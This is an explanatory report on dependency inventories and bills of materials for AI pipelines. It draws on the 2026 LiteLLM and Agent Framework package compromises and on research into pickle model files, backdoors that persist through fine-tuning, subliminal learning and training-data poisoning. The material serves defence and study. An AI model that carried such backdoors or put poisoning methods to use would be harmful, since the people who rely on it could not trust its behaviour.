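# Tracking dependencies across AI pipelines: inventories, bills of materials and how well they work

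## What an AI pipeline depends on, and what it means to track it

An AI pipeline is the chain of steps and parts that turns data and code into a running AI system, from data collection and training to deployment and use. A dependency is anything the system needs that somebody makes or runs separately from it. Tracking dependencies means keeping a record of them, so that the system's owner can find and replace any that turn out to be faulty or malicious. Software teams have kept such records of code libraries for years, at first mostly to manage their licences. An AI system needs models, datasets and services from other organisations as well as code libraries, so its record has to include those too.

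### An insurer's document assistant

Claims staff at an imaginary insurer want to ask questions about policies, letters and medical reports, so a small team builds them a document assistant.

The team first downloads a public dataset of insurance questions with good answers and adds examples from the insurer's own closed claims. Together these form the fine-tuning dataset, a set of examples for adjusting an existing model to a narrower job. The public dataset may itself contain examples that its creators copied from older datasets.

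The team then downloads the base model, a general-purpose language model that another organisation trained and put on a public site. The download is mostly very large files of weights, the numbers that determine the model's output. The team trains the base model on its dataset to produce a new set of weights, the fine-tuned model.

Training and the finished application both depend on Python packages, which are bundles of code that developers publish in public registries. The team picks about a dozen, including a gateway library. The fine-tuned model handles routine questions, but difficult ones go to larger models that outside companies run on their own servers. The gateway library gives the assistant a single way to call all of these larger models, so it handles the insurer's access keys for each service. The hosted models are also dependencies, although the insurer never receives a copy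 of them.

A document database stores the policies and letters. When a claims handler asks a question, the assistant looks up the relevant passages and passes them to the model along with the question. Finally, the team packs the application, its packages and the fine-tuned model into a container image, a bundle that also holds pieces of an operating system and runs the same way on any suitable server. The team builds this image on top of a ready-made one that somebody else publishes.

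| Dependency | Who makes or runs it | Where it enters | What a scan of the running system would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning dataset | Public dataset's creators, and the insurer | Training | Nothing; only its effect on the weights remains |
| Base model | Outside developer | Training | Altered weights, probably under a new name |
| Python packages | Many separate developers | Training and deployment | Package files, except those used only in training |
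| Gateway library | Outside developers | Deployment | Package files |
| Hosted models | Outside companies | Use | The addresses to which requests go |
| Document database | Vendor or open-source project | Deployment | A separate program, with its own dependencies |
| Ready-made container image | Outside publisher | Deployment | Operating-system files |

The dataset is harder to deal with. If someone planted bad examples in it, deleting the files after training does not help, because the examples have already shaped the weights. Inspecting the server will not show that the insurer used that dataset either, so someone has to record its use at the time.

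### Direct and transitive dependencies

The team gives a list of Python packages to a package manager, a program that fetches each package, along with any packages it requires, and repeats this until nothing is missing. The gateway library is a direct dependency because the team chose it. The packages installed because the gateway library requires them are transitive dependencies. A dozen direct dependencies can bring in many times that number of transitive ones, which most of the team will never have heard of.

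Models and datasets also descend from earlier ones. The base model may itself be a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, and may inherit its defects. This chain of descent is called the model's lineage. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, calls lineage critical for tracing inherited risks. It also acknowledges that lineage is hard to document precisely once developers have merged models or retrained them heavily.

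A useful record of a component gives both its name and its version, the label that the producer attaches to a particular release, because producers change their packages and a flaw usually affects only some releases. If the list kept by the insurer's team allows version "2.3 or later" of the gateway library, the package manager may install 2.3.1 on Monday and 2.4.0 on Friday, with no change to the list. A lock file removes that ambiguity because the package manager records in it the exact version of every package it selected.

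Somebody could replace a file without changing its version label. A hash can reveal the swap because it is a short value computed from the file's contents, and it changes if the file changes. The insurer can compute the hash of its copy and compare it with the hash of a copy it trusts. A match shows that the two copies are identical but not that they are safe, since the hashes would also match if the publisher's original was malicious. Hashes also don't suit every part of the pipeline. Friedman and Leiserson note that they are difficult to use with very large datasets and shared collections of documents, and the insurer can't hash a hosted model because it doesn't have the file.

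### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, puts these details into a standard form that other programs can read. The Department of Commerce's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) set the US baseline of seven fields: supplier, component name, version, other unique identifiers, dependency relationship, the record's author, and the time the record was created. For the insurer, one entry would list the gateway library's name, its developers, version 2.3.1 and an identifier for looking it up in databases of known flaws, and would record that the assistant includes it. Other entries would cover the packages beneath it in the same way. The dependency relationships let a reader trace an obscure package up to the application that contains it.

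An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, extends the same idea to models, datasets and other parts specific to AI. It supplements the SBOM. Rashno, Suriyawongkul and colleagues (2025) describe how one AIBOM specification was developed as an extension of SPDX, an existing SBOM standard. Friedman and Leiserson hold that any AIBOM must include a full SBOM or be supplied with one. For the insurer, an AIBOM would add the base model, its origin and lineage, the fine-tuning dataset and, where possible, hashes.

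*A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) traces the bill of materials to the itemised drawings of First World War weapons makers. The SPDX format appeared in 2011 to help companies keep track of licences, and CycloneDX, a rival format designed for security, followed in 2018. That year a branch of the US Department of Commerce also began bringing companies and experts together to agree on a definition of a software bill of materials (SBOM). A presidential order on cybersecurity in May 2021 gave the department 60 days to publish the minimum elements of an SBOM, and it did so on 12 July.

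Five months later, in December 2021, the public learned of a flaw in Log4j, a free Java component that programs use to log their activity. The flaw made it easy for attackers to take control of systems containing Log4j, which developers had embedded in thousands of other packages. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US inquiry, found that no list existed of where developers had built it in. One federal department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response. Organisations that already understood their own use of Log4j generally responded best. The board also asked representatives of organisations that had SBOMs, and none reported having used them to find the flaw. It partly blamed inconsistent fields, missing version information and a lack of automation.

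The episode is good evidence that organisations needed such records, but it provides no evidence that SBOMs, as they stood, met the need. The finding about the best responders also needs some care, because it rests on interviews and written answers from nearly 80 organisations and individuals. The organisations that knew where Log4j was also tended to have more technical resources and better-rehearsed procedures, and the board could not separate the effect of the inventory from that of everything else.

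Serious work on extending software bills of materials (SBOMs) to AI began in 2023. CycloneDX added fields for models and data that June. In August, Lai and Spring, two officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), argued in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that AI is software, so models and their dependencies, including data, belong in SBOMs. In June 2025, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2025) made this a joint position of the seven governments' cybersecurity agencies. The group followed it in May 2026 with a detailed but voluntary list of elements for these SBOMs (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026).

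General SBOM guidance has been slower to address AI. In 2026, CISA and partner agencies in more than a dozen countries replaced the 2021 US minimum elements for SBOMs. The new edition applies to all software, including AI, but it adds no fields for models or datasets and allows an SBOM to leave out files that are not code. An SBOM for the document assistant could therefore fully comply while omitting the fine-tuning dataset and, arguably, the model weights.

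### The question a record has to answer

Suppose a researcher reports that version 2.3.1 of the gateway library contains code that steals access keys. The insurer has to find out whether that version is in its systems, where it is, and who must act.

The insurer needs only one matching entry to answer "yes". Ruling out the bad version across the company is much harder, because it takes a record that covers all of the insurer's systems and all their transitive dependencies. The Department of Commerce called this the ability to "prove the negative" and said it requires a complete or nearly complete map of dependencies. But its 2021 minimum required only the top-level components, with enough detail for someone to look up the rest. Under the 2026 edition, an SBOM should list every component, including transitive ones, so that recipients who do not find the faulty component in it can conclude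 that the flaw does not affect them.

That conclusion is only as reliable as the record's coverage, the share of real dependencies it lists. Both editions therefore tell authors to mark what they don't know. If an entry lists no dependencies, the package may have none, or nobody may have checked, and the difference matters a lot in an emergency.

Knowing where the library is installed means knowing every copy's location, not just the name of an application. The library may be in the image on the claims servers, in a forgotten test copy, and on two developers' laptops. It may also be in a fraud-detection tool whose builders got it through another package without choosing it. Each of these places needs attention because each may have held different keys.

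Who must act depends on who controls the part. The insurer's own team can rebuild the assistant with a clean version of the library. If the flaw is inside the document database, the team may have to wait for the vendor, as many organisations did with Log4j. For software that runs as a service, the Department of Commerce puts the duty to understand and fix flaws on the provider. With a hosted model, the insurer can stop sending requests, replace its keys and ask the provider questions, but it cannot fix the flaw itself. A bill of materials helps the insurer find who is responsible outside the company, since it names the producer. Neither edition of the minimum elements has a field for the person inside the insurer who is responsible for the assistant, so the insurer has to record that elsewhere.

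### Inventory and visibility

An inventory is a list of components. Visibility means having a current list and knowing which running systems each entry belongs to. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but an organisation can have an inventory without visibility, and many probably do.

The insurer might make an accurate SBOM in March, when it builds the assistant with gateway version 2.3.1. In April it rebuilds the image, and the package manager installs version 2.4.0. One regional office misses the update and keeps running the March image. The March and April SBOMs each still describe their own build accurately, but neither records which offices run which build. To find that out, the security team needs another record that links each build to the servers running it.

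The Department of Commerce described SBOM data as primarily static, describing one build at one point in time, while knowledge of flaws keeps changing. A component with no known flaws may be found dangerous days later, even though it hasn't changed. The department therefore advised keeping information about flaws separately and matching it against SBOMs as it comes in. CISA and its partners ask for a new SBOM with every new build or release, which keeps the list current but doesn't show where each build went.

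Old records are useful too. Even if the malicious gateway library was in use for only three days in April, the insurer needs to know, because the thief may have the keys. A list of what is running today would omit the library and falsely reassure the insurer. The Department of Commerce raised the same point about cloud providers, suggesting that government customers might want to know whether a provider could tell if its system had previously contained a given component.

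AI systems widen the gap between the list and the running system. The assistant's answers depend partly on which documents the database returns and how the hosted models behave that day, and both can change without a new build. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that an AIBOM can show what a system is made from but cannot fully capture its state or behaviour at a particular moment.

### Where tracking sits in a security programme

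Security programmes usually put this work near the start. In the best-known model, the Cybersecurity Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the "Identify" function, which includes keeping track of assets, comes before "Protect", "Detect" and "Respond". The later functions depend on it. The insurer cannot restrict the gateway library's access to keys unless it knows the library is there, and it will struggle to notice a strange connection from the assistant unless it knows which connections are normal. When an alarm comes, it has to find the affected copies before it can replace them.

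In December 2025 NIST (2025) released a preliminary draft that applies the framework to AI. Securing AI system components is the first of its three areas of focus. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the draft's advice on inventories covers models, data, agents, access keys and the interfaces programs use to call one another, together with "their integrations and permissions". Including permissions is useful because the inventory would then show that the insurer's gateway library can read the keys to every hosted model the company pays for, whereas a plain list would show only that the insurer has the library.

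The Log4j inquiry gave similar advice in 2022. Its board recommended that all organisations keep an accurate inventory of their technology and applications, and that CISA work with federal agencies to map both direct and indirect software dependencies across the government. But experts told the board that cataloguing software components at such depth could take a prohibitive amount of labour, and the board concluded that the tools to do it at scale did not yet exist.

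## How one compromised component reaches many AI systems

A directed graph of the insurer's document assistant would have a box for every component and an arrow from each box to whatever depends on it. The arrows from the gateway library lead to the assistant, to the fraud-detection tool that got the library through another package, and to the developers' laptops. All of these are downstream of the library, so a malicious release could reach any of them.

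The malicious version reaches them only if the package manager chooses it while the registry still offers it, and something then runs the code. A diagram also has to show whether an arrow means installing a company's package or calling its servers. In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and of two on PyPI, the main registry for Python. One of the two on PyPI was the package that the company Mistral AI provides for calling its models. LiteLLM, a real gateway library much like the insurer's, also passes requests to Mistral's models. But LiteLLM (2026) told its users that the attack had not affected them, because its code calls Mistral's servers directly and never installs Mistral's package.

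Some dependencies don't appear in the finished product. Software projects use automated build servers to test, assemble and publish their releases, and a tool that runs on such a server can often read the passwords and keys stored there. A malicious tool can use those keys to tamper with a product it isn't part of.

### Does connection multiply risk?

People who write about supply chains often say that connecting systems multiplies the risk. Some simple arithmetic supports part of that claim.

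Suppose a system has n components, each with the same chance p of being compromised in a given year, and suppose that the compromises are independent of one another. Each component stays clean with probability 1 - p, and all of them stay clean with probability (1 - p)^n. The chance that at least one is compromised is therefore:

1 - (1 - p)^n

With 500 components and a 1 in 10,000 chance of compromise for each (p = 0.0001), the chance that at least one is compromised is about 4.9%. The insurer's dozen direct dependencies alone would carry a risk of only 0.12%, so nearly all of the risk comes from packages the team never chose. With 1,000 components the figure is 9.5%. For small risks like these, the formula gives nearly the same answer as n times p, so the risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of components.

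To see the effect of sharing a component, suppose 1,000 pipelines each rely on one critical component that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being compromised. Either each pipeline has its own component, or they all share the same one.

| | 1,000 separate components | One shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of pipelines hit | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none is hit | 36.8% | 99.9% |
| Chance that more than five are hit | About 0.06% | 0.1% |
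| Chance that all 1,000 are hit | Effectively zero | 0.1% |

On average, one pipeline is hit in both cases. A company that owns a single pipeline faces the same 0.1% chance either way. The difference matters to anyone who has to worry about all 1,000, such as a regulator or a large company with many teams. With separate components, they would face a small incident in most years. With a shared component, they would usually face none, but any incident would hit all 1,000 pipelines at once.

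Both calculations hold p fixed, but sharing probably changes it. Attackers have more reason to target a component that thousands of systems use, but more people also look at a popular component, and its maintainers may be better funded. The expected number of pipelines hit would rise from one to three if sharing made a compromise three times as likely, and fall to about 0.3 if it made one a third as likely. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

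The assumption of independence is harder to defend, because an attacker who compromises one component may find credentials for another. Suppose a package has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being compromised by itself. Its developers also run a build tool with a 1 in 1,000 chance, and one time in ten a compromised tool gives the attacker the password for publishing the package. The tool adds 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 to the package's own risk, which doubles it. Anyone downstream of the package also takes on this extra risk, usually without having heard of the tool. These numbers are invented, but a very similar compromise happened in March 2026.

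### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

Like the insurer's gateway library, LiteLLM handles its users' access keys for many hosted models. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), people and machines install it 15 to 20 million times a week.

The attack began with Trivy, a free security scanner that many projects run on their build servers to look for known flaws. Trivy can also produce software inventories. According to Akamai (2026), a security and cloud company, an attacker exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's code repository on GitHub and stole an access token, which works like a password for programs.

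Three weeks later, on 19 March, the attackers, a group researchers call TeamPCP, published a poisoned version of Trivy. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that they changed 75 of the 76 version tags for the edition of Trivy that runs inside GitHub's build system. A tag is a label that points to a particular copy of the code, and the project's owner can move it. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the attackers rewrote the tags to point to their own release. A project set to use a specific old version of the scanner could still get the malicious one under the same label.

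LiteLLM ran Trivy as part of its build process. PyPI states that the Trivy compromise exposed an API token, and that malicious releases of LiteLLM followed. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says only that the company believes the attack started with Trivy. In both accounts, the attackers used the project's publishing credentials to upload their own packages straight to PyPI, so they did not need to change LiteLLM's source code.

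LiteLLM version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. Neither had a matching release on LiteLLM's GitHub page. Both contained code that searched the machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, encrypted whatever it found and sent it to the attackers. In 1.82.7 the code was in LiteLLM's gateway server program. Version 1.82.8 also installed a start-up file that ran every time Python started, whether or not anyone was using LiteLLM.

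An engineer at FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM in its research product, found the malware after accidentally installing it. According to the timeline in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), his code editor started an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to an AI model, at 10:58. The server required LiteLLM, so the package manager installed the newest version, which was six minutes old, along with 76 other packages. The engineer's main project also used LiteLLM, but he had limited it to older versions, and it was running the harmless 1.70.4. Checking that project's dependency list would therefore have missed the malware running on the same laptop.

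He noticed only because the attackers had made a mistake, without which the theft could have continued undetected for much longer. Their start-up file launched a new copy of Python, which ran the start-up file again, until about 11,000 processes had overwhelmed the machine. At 11:09 he forced it to restart. He then investigated with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, which at first attributed the crash to its own tools and classified the suspicious commands as normal. By 11:40 he had used it to trace the problem to LiteLLM. At 11:58 he downloaded a fresh copy in an isolated environment, confirmed that PyPI was still serving the malware, and reported it.

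Accounts disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM said about 40 minutes, and *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), its founders' write-up of a public meeting about the attack, repeats that figure. PyPI said 2 hours 32 minutes passed between the upload and the quarantine, when it blocked further installations. PyPI is in a better position to know, because it received the uploads and imposed the quarantine. Its timeline also fits the other evidence. It puts the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the 10:39 upload, which is 11:58, when FutureSearch's engineer sent his email. If the packages had been live for only 40 minutes, they would have disappeared at about 11:19, and he could not have downloaded one at 11:58.

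The download figures differ for the same reason. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, reported Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the full period. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of installations were taking whatever version was newest, based on LiteLLM's usual traffic of about 1,700 installations a minute.

Neither figure is a count of victims. One build server may download the same package dozens of times, and some of the machines that downloaded it will have held nothing worth stealing. The damage can also be greater than the figures suggest, because a team may build one downloaded package into a container image and run that image on a hundred servers.

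Hnyk's analysis also gives a rough idea of how far the malware could have spread. It found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which had no version limit that would have kept the malicious releases out. Someone could therefore have received the malware through any of more than 2,000 packages without choosing LiteLLM. LiteLLM reported that customers running its official container image were unaffected because the build for that image specified exact versions of its dependencies.

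Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy to a worm on npm, then to KICS, another security scanner, then to LiteLLM, and on 27 March to Telnyx, a Python package for a communications service. PyPI took 3 hours 42 minutes to quarantine the Telnyx releases. The article describes a cycle in which the attackers steal credentials from developers' machines, use them to poison more packages, and steal more credentials from whoever installs those packages.

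The same group compromised Trivy, KICS and LiteLLM in under a week, though a team that used all three might well have counted them as unrelated suppliers. The earlier calculation of 4.9% leaves out linked compromises like these, so it is a poor guide to bad years, when a company may have to deal with several compromised components at once while its staff are still replacing the keys that the first one exposed.

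### LiteLLM again, in October

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stronger checks. It also adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that lets a project's build system publish releases using credentials that expire quickly. These replaced the kind of long-lived token the attackers had stolen. In October, a new attacker got in by another route and took over the build system.

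Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the second compromise to 27 May, when a LiteLLM developer mistakenly published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The company quickly noticed and removed the file. It also recognised that the key needed to be cancelled, but never cancelled it.

According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attacker used the key on 10 October to enter the agent system, which held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. This required only limited access, but the token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all of the owner's permissions. The attacker used it to steal tokens from two more engineers. Eleven days later, the attacker overrode the rules protecting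 LiteLLM's code and pointed the release system at a lookalike repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen.

The one remaining safeguard was that publishing a release normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That same week, the company had relaxed this rule to get fixes out faster, so that any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it.

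LiteLLM version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23. The malicious container images were available for longer, from 11:46 until 14:20, under labels that included "latest". The official image, which had been the safe choice in March, was now one of the ways to get infected. LiteLLM later wrote that its own release pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malware, so a customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

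Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that Wiz, a cloud security company, estimated about 49,000 downloads. He also writes that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users, but a download count can't establish how many users were affected. He reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, someone was trying the stolen keys on Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models the keys gave access to.

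An inventory would probably not have prevented this. The leaked key and the over-powerful token weren't software components, so a bill of materials for LiteLLM wouldn't have included them. Someone reading a list of the agent system's permissions might have noticed the token.

### Microsoft's Agent Framework in November

Microsoft's Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out tasks. On 17 November 2026, somebody published malicious versions of its main Python package. Version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC and version 1.26.2 at 21:08, according to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026, written for Wiz). Both were gone from PyPI by 21:30. As in the LiteLLM attacks, the code ran whenever Python started and collected credentials, here mostly for Microsoft's cloud.

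Nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker got permission to publish. The evidence suggests a direct upload, as with LiteLLM in March. Read found no matching release in Microsoft's repository and no malicious code in its main branch. The project normally releases each version in two forms, with a core package of the same version number, but 1.26.1 came in only one form and still required core version 1.26.0. Another Microsoft package was attacked in a similar way earlier in the year after its PyPI token was stolen, although Read had not linked the two attacks. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) noted on 22 November that Microsoft had still not explained how the attacker got access. Three days later, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026), Microsoft confirmed that both releases were unauthorised. It had taken the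 project's code repository offline as a precaution and did not say when it would restore it.

Removing a compromised package doesn't help much while the attacker can still publish another. According to KBY Technologies, the malicious version 1.26.1 was replaced by the clean 1.26.0, but the attacker then uploaded 1.26.2, which contained the same malware under different file names. Anyone who had searched for the first version's files would have missed the second's.

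This attack seems to have reached far fewer systems than either LiteLLM attack. Read confirmed that the attacker's collection point had captured at most 50 requests. Download volume explains some of the difference. The Agent Framework package gets about 41,000 downloads a week, or roughly 240 an hour, while LiteLLM gets about 100,000 an hour, so an hour's exposure of LiteLLM affects about 400 times as many downloads. But the 50 captured requests could still contain working keys to 50 companies' cloud accounts.

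### Model files that run code

All three attacks went through ordinary Python packages and would have worked just as well against an online shop that used the same packages. AI pipelines also have attack routes of their own, including the file that contains the model.

Many developers save models in a Python format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, and these can include calls to other functions. Python follows the instructions when it loads the file, so a harmful one planted there runs before anyone uses the model, with all the permissions of the person who loads it. At the insurer, that would probably happen on the training server, which has access to closed claims and medical reports.

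People don't expect loading a model to run code, because they think of the weights as data. A developer who would never run a stranger's program may load a stranger's model just to try it. A safer format called safetensors avoids the problem by storing only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged. But in 2025 the paper *PickleBall*, by Andreas Kellas and colleagues, found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, still used pickle, a format that can run code when a model is loaded.

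That figure measures how many models could carry harmful code, and only a tiny fraction do. Counts of suspicious files are lower. In April 2025 Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face, reported finding 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues across 51,700 models, after checking 4.47 million model versions. A harmless file with an unusual instruction can trigger a warning, so 51,700 is not a count of attacks.

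Scanners also miss some malicious models. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not marked as unsafe. Kellas and colleagues found that the scanners they tested failed to identify some known malicious models.

Another defence is to keep the pickle format but restrict which functions a file may call as it loads. This works for many models, but Kellas and colleagues found that about 15% of the popular pickle models would not load under such restrictions, which gives their users a reason to turn the protection off. The restrictions can also be flawed. In April 2025 the developers of PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for training models, disclosed that its restricted loading mode could still let a malicious file run code. They had already fixed the flaw in version 2.6, so the insurer's safety when it opens a model can depend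 on which version of PyTorch it uses.

Some models also come with separate Python files that the user has to run before the model will work. Converting the weights to safetensors doesn't remove the risk from those files. The insurer should treat them as software from an outside supplier and list them in its inventory like any other package.

### Faults inherited from a base model

A model can be dangerous even if its file is safe to open, because the fault may be in what the model has learned. For example, the model may give bad medical advice or have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

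Fine-tuning does not check a model for faults. If the insurer's examples are all about policies and claims, training is unlikely to change how the model reacts to a strange trigger phrase that never appears in them.

The best direct measurement of this comes from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper by Yiming Zhang, Javier Rando and colleagues. They trained language models of several sizes from scratch, up to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), with harmful material in 0.1% of the training data. They then trained the models further to make them helpful and harmless chatbots. Three of the four attacks they tried still had a measurable effect afterwards. Those three made the model produce gibberish, shifted the opinions it expressed, or got it to reveal its private instructions. The fourth attack, which was meant to make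 the model ignore its safety training, did not have a lasting effect. The gibberish attack survived even when harmful material made up only 0.001% of the data.

So fine-tuning removes some faults from a model but can leave others in place. The insurer can't tell in advance which kind its model has, and it would have to test the model without knowing the trigger.

One base model can have many descendants. Alibaba said in April 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 models from its Qwen family. A serious fault in a popular base model can affect every pipeline built on it at once. Such a fault is also harder to repair than a bad package. After PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM code, users could replace their keys, install a clean version and carry on. If a developer publishes a corrected base model, models already fine-tuned from the old one stay as they are. Each owner has to find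 out that their model is affected and then repeat the fine-tuning from the new weights.

Faults can also pass between related models through data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, published in July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it generate number sequences. They then filtered the sequences and used them to fine-tune a second copy of the original model. This copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the data never mentioned owls. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

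A fondness for owls is harmless and the experiment was artificial, but the researchers got similar results with a model they had trained to behave badly. Developers now generate a lot of training data with other models. If the insurer did so, inspecting the examples might not be enough to show how they would affect its own model. It would also need to know which model wrote them and whether that model shared an ancestor with its own.

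### Poisoned training data

Attackers can also plant harmful examples in training data and wait for someone to train a model on them. Large training sets include text from millions of web pages, many of which anyone can edit or buy. It is hard to determine how much of the data an attacker has to control for the attack to work.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested whether an attacker needs to poison a certain percentage of a model's training data, as many researchers had assumed. If so, larger training sets would be safer, because even 0.1% of a huge collection is an enormous number of documents. The paper was published in October 2025 by a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

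The team trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of text suited to its size. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack was unreliable with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training data. The team saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

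If the number of documents an attacker needs to plant stays at around 250 as training sets grow, adding clean text gives little protection. Each new source a developer adds also gives an attacker another place to plant documents.

The result has limits, since gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and users would soon notice it. The team did not establish whether the number stays constant for much larger models, or for subtler harms such as inserting flaws into code. A real attacker would also have to get the documents past any filters the developer uses and into the training set, whereas the experiment put them there directly.

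A study in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 looked at a more realistic kind of harm, medical misinformation. Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads) with false claims about vaccines, which increased the harmful content in the model's answers by 4.8%. The effect was small, but the poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on the standard medical tests, so a buyer comparing their scores would have had no reason to prefer a clean one.

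These studies show that poisoning can work, but there is no good estimate of how many public datasets contain deliberately planted examples. By contrast, attackers compromised LiteLLM and Agent Framework three times in eight months and stole working credentials. A security team with limited time should probably secure its packages and access keys first.

Data still needs attention, because a poisoned dataset can go unnoticed for far longer than the two and a half hours that the malicious version of LiteLLM lasted in March. The insurer has particular reason to be careful because part of its fine-tuning data comes from closed claims, and claimants write much of the text in claim files.

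## What a bill of materials for an AI system records

If the developer of a base model discovers a backdoor in it, the insurer has to find every model it built from that one. If researchers find planted examples in a public dataset, the insurer has to find every model it trained on that dataset. A list of packages doesn't help with either search. On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a list of 50 elements that an SBOM for AI should contain, grouped into seven clusters.

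| Cluster | Elements | What it describes | Example for the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The record itself | Who wrote it, when, and with which tool |
| System | 9 | The AI system as a whole | Which outside services receive the assistant's questions |
| Models | 13 | Each model | The fine-tuned model's name, version and hash |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset | Where the fine-tuning examples came from |
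| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system | Python libraries, and a link to a hardware list |
| Security | 4 | Protections, and where to look up known flaws | Filters on what users can type |
| Performance | 2 | Security test results and day-to-day operation | Uptime |

### What the less obvious elements are for

Many models on public sites have similar names, so a name is a poor way to look one up. The agencies therefore want each model to have at least one identifier that a program can search for in a database. A common kind is the package URL, or purl. For a model on Hugging Face, it gives the site, the owner, the model's name and a commit hash, which identifies one saved version of the model's files. If a warning includes the purl of a faulty model, the insurer's software can search all the company's records for it.

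The hash of the weights shows whether the insurer's copy is identical to the one in the warning. The record also has to name the hash algorithm, because different algorithms give different values for the same file. An author without access to the file should write "unknown", as the insurer would for every hosted model.

The generation context is the stage at which the record was made (before, during or after the build), which determines what its author could have seen. A tool that reads the insurer's source code before the build finds the packages the team asked for, while one that examines the finished container image finds the packages it contains but no trace of the fine-tuning dataset. So a missing dataset in a record made after the build is only weak evidence that none was used.

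Dataset provenance covers who created the data, where it came from, and how they collected, cleaned and labelled it. It helps the insurer judge who could have planted harmful examples. Anyone can edit some of the web pages a crawler collects, but far fewer people can tamper with data a company buys under contract. For synthetic data, the agencies ask how it was created. They don't explicitly ask which model wrote it, although the experiment with the owl-loving model suggests this can matter.

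Two of the system elements deal with data in use. One describes how data moves between the system's components and any outside services. The other describes how the system uses that data, including whether anyone uses it to improve a model. If a hosted model's provider suffered a breach, these entries would help the insurer work out which claimant information it had sent to that provider.

The agencies ask that a bill of materials link to a database of known flaws rather than copy its contents, which is consistent with the Department of Commerce's advice to store data on flaws separately from the bill of materials.

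The list is less convincing in places. A Python library could go under the system, under infrastructure or in a model's description, so a program searching for it has to check all three. No element records a model's file format, which would distinguish a pickle file from a safetensors one. The performance cluster includes uptime and response times, which change constantly and don't show what went into the system.

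### "Includes" and "derived from"

The agencies want the record to show when one component includes another or is largely derived from another. These links turn the list into a graph, so a program can start at a faulty component and trace everything that component affects.

For packages, inclusion is the most important relationship. The assistant includes the gateway library, and the library's files are in the container image, where a scanner can find them even if nobody recorded the link. Derivation matters mainly for forks, which are modified copies of someone else's project. A fork may still contain a flaw that the original project has fixed, and warnings about the flaw may not mention the fork by name.

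Models are different because people often make them by altering other models. The insurer's fine-tuned model has a new name and a hash that doesn't match the base model's, and the base model's files aren't in the container image. Without a recorded link, the insurer may struggle to tell that the two models are related.

Suppose the base model has a backdoor. The insurer's software starts at the base model, follows a "derived from" link to the fine-tuned model and then an "includes" link to the assistant. If the record contained only "includes" links, the search would stop at the base model and wrongly report that nothing else was affected.

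The G7 list puts a model's lineage in the model's description, along with its capabilities and limitations, rather than in a separate element. A person can read it there, but a program can trace it reliably only if it is recorded as a "derived from" relationship.

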